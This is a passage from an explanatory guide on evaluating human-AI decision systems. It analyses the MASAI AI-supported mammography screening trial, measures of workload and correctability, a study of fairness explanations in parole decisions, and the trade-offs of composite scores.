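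An evaluator who requires a system to pass on all three outcomes doesn't need a stricter significance threshold, because a lucky result on one outcome isn't enough to pass. But if each test has a 90% chance of passing a system that deserves to pass, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all three is only 73%, so the evaluator has to plan for a larger sample. If success on any one of the three outcomes is enough, the evaluator does need a stricter threshold, because a useless system has three chances to pass by luck.

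### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish breast screening trial shows how this works with real outcomes. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could make some second readings unnecessary.

Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists turned on these marks after reading the images without them.

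MASAI tested AI-supported reading rather than explanations. The marks resemble the heatmaps in the circuit-board experiment, but the AI group also had risk scores and fewer readers. No group had the scores without the marks, so the trial can't show what the marks contributed. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can measure augmentation but not synergy.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used the rate of interval cancers as the primary outcome. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one, and they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was not inferior, with superiority as a secondary hypothesis. They set the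 non-inferiority margin at 20% more interval cancers, after considering how the number of these cancers might trade off against radiologists' workload.

They also planned a safety check after about 80,000 women, with a minimum of three cancers found per 1,000 women screened. The AI group easily exceeded this with 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. However, the minimum was so low that detection could have fallen two-fifths below the control group's rate and still have met it. The gain over the control group was not quite significant at that stage (p = 0.052), and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial team reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

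The table combines the results for all the women. The workload, detection and false-positive figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The rest come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. A false positive is a woman whom the radiologists recalled for more tests but who did not have cancer.

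| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings about difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
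| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support comes close to dominating double reading. Its only disadvantages were seven more false positives and 65 more consensus meetings, and neither rate differed by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. It found 76 more cancers, so its net benefit is higher unless a false positive is nearly 11 times as bad as a missed cancer, which few people would claim.

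The primary outcome was much less certain than the other results. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just inside the limit of 1.2. The published rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By the usual formula for such a ratio, two more cases in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past the limit, and 93 cases in both groups would have put it at about 1.33. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse, but it passed only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group in the sample.

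Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist outside the trial team, calling the 12% reduction in interval cancers a clinically relevant improvement. A position paper by an expert panel, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the same reduction as nonsignificant. The panel's description fits the data better, since they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its non-inferiority goal but did not establish superiority on its primary outcome.

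It is also unclear how much women benefited from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 could be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Some could be cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers most likely to be overdiagnosed, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. They say that later screening rounds have to confirm the benefit. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the share of cancers found at screening, so that measure can't show how much the women benefited.

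The 44% fall in workload is in the number of readings, and the published workload figures don't include reading times. A radiologist who reads the images once without marks and again with them may take longer over each examination. Readings in the AI group would have had to take about 80% longer on average to cancel out the reduction in readings, which seems unlikely.

The 20% margin can be turned into an exchange rate in the same way as the margins for brakes. With the trial's final numbers, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 more women with interval cancers, in return for about 48,000 fewer readings. The margin therefore allowed up to one extra interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. Lång and colleagues don't state this rate, and a health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably reject it.

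The MASAI trial team has not relied on a full set of prices. Hernström and colleagues say that whether the time saved is worth the money depends on what the AI costs, and that an economic analysis was under way. A health service outside Sweden would need its own analysis, because MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly experienced and recalled few women by international standards.

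### Outcomes that are hard to price

Some outcomes matter to the people doing the work or the people they judge, but have no obvious equivalent in minutes or missed defects. The evaluator can still measure these outcomes and set limits on them.

Mental workload is how much of a person's attention and effort a task takes. Counting tasks doesn't measure it. For example, the radiologists in MASAI's AI group did fewer readings, but most of the time they were the only person reading an examination, and some may have found that more of a strain. Evaluators usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. Evaluators can also add a small second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. People who respond more slowly probably have less attention to spare.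 Such a measure can reveal a problem before errors increase, because people often keep up their performance for an hour by trying harder.

To test controllability, the evaluator has to give inspectors a specific goal, such as making the system flag every part with a stain, and record how many achieve it and how long they take. For correctability, the evaluator would record how long an inspector needs to correct a wrong output and whether the AI repeats the mistake on the next similar part. Checking for repeated mistakes matters because an inspector who can overrule a single output may still have to overrule the same mistake many times.

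*Measures for explainable AI* allows a correction to be judged against either the true state of affairs or the user's own judgement of what the machine should have concluded. These standards can conflict, since a system that is easy to correct is also easy to correct wrongly. Evaluators should therefore report correctability alongside how often users keep correct outputs. In the MASAI trial, the AI flagged about 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues argue that this shows why radiologists should make the final decision, as they kept false positives low by discarding the AI's mistakes. The AI couldn't recall women by itself, so the trial doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists also discarded.

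A system can only improve performance if people use it. If explanations prevent 10 misses per 1,000 parts but only 60% of inspectors leave them switched on, the gain is about 6 misses per 1,000, assuming that explanations help those inspectors as much as they would have helped the rest. To measure adoption, the evaluator can let people choose a version of the system for the last block of cases and count how many still use it a month later.

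People's willingness to use a system is weak evidence that it works. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that doctors would not accept the diagnoses of early medical systems on faith, which led developers to build the first systems that explained themselves. But it adds that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations and adopt a system because of them. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and they would presumably have chosen to keep it. High adoption should count in a system's favour only after the system has passed tests of how well people do the work with it.

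### Fairness

Fairness concerns how errors and decisions are distributed across different groups of people, and it has several definitions, which can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A bank that approves only these 90 people satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups among people who would repay. It violates demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate for each group as a whole. The evaluator should state in the plan which definition they are using.

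Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, treated fairness as an outcome of the person and the AI together, not just of the AI. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had adjusted the profiles so that race and sex carried no information about reoffending. Each participant worked under three conditions: alone, with a simulated AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which facts contributed to the bias. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

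The gap in the table is the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy on the two racial groups or the two sexes. Usability is a score from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire.

| | Person alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap between racial groups, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap between sexes, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
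| Usability score | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but both gaps shrank significantly and the system became harder to use. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer and that designers must weigh this against the loss of usability. If they are right, a firm that judged the charts only on accuracy and usability would reject a useful explanation.

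The last row of the table suggests that most or all of the improvement could come from asking more questions in the conditions with AI. Someone who makes four decisions about each racial group will usually show a gap by luck, even if they are unbiased. If they are right 60% of the time, the average gap is about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, and the measured gaps follow almost the same pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and report that the different numbers of questions did not significantly affect the variability, but their published averages are still hard to distinguish from luck.

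An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving every condition the same number of decisions. Adding up all participants' results before calculating the gap, and keeping track of which group did worse, also helps because random gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Participants' biases in opposite directions would cancel out too, which is why Daish and colleagues ignored the direction, so the evaluator should also check how much individuals differ. The firm can then set a limit on the gap, as it does for false alarms. Testing against that limit requires many cases from the smallest group to tell a fair system from an unfair one.

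### One score or several

Some researchers want evaluators to combine the different outcomes into a single score. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that many of the experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis measured only overall accuracy, although rare errors can be extremely harmful in work such as reading scans or setting bail. They suggest composite measures that account for how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it does. They also encourage researchers to consider completion time and financial cost.

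The main argument for a composite score is that the firm will choose a system anyway, and any choice implies some exchange rate between outcomes. A formula makes that rate visible, so people can object to it. If the evaluator fixes the formula in the plan, this also removes the temptation to pick whichever outcome came out well. Such a composite is better than counting correct decisions per minute, because its weights are based on how serious the errors are, while the weights in a ratio follow from its arithmetic.

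The argument against a composite score is that a gain on one outcome can hide a loss on another. In the MASAI trial, the number of readings fell so much that a score combining readings with interval cancers could have improved even if more women had developed cancers that screening had missed. MASAI avoided this by making interval cancers the primary outcome, with their own non-inferiority margin. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends using many measures because a person working with an explainable AI is a complex system, but it warns that many measurements burden the participants.

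A small change in one weight can also reverse a composite's ranking. Suppose the firm counts a false alarm as 2 minutes and a miss as 80. The total per 1,000 parts is then 1,333 minutes for the inspector with the explained AI and 1,290 for the unexplained AI alone, so the AI alone does better. If a miss counts as 100 minutes, the totals are 1,533 and 1,590, and the inspector with the explained AI does better. A reader who sees only the first pair of totals can't tell that the ranking depends on a weight the firm probably guessed.

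Publishing the separate outcomes solves this problem because readers can apply their own weights. They cannot recover the misses, false alarms and minutes from a total, so researchers who expect others to reuse their results should always report the outcomes separately. A firm with one decision to make can use a composite score as well, with limits on individual outcomes that gains in others cannot offset. For the aircraft brakes, a system that missed more defects than the current one would fail, however many minutes it saved.
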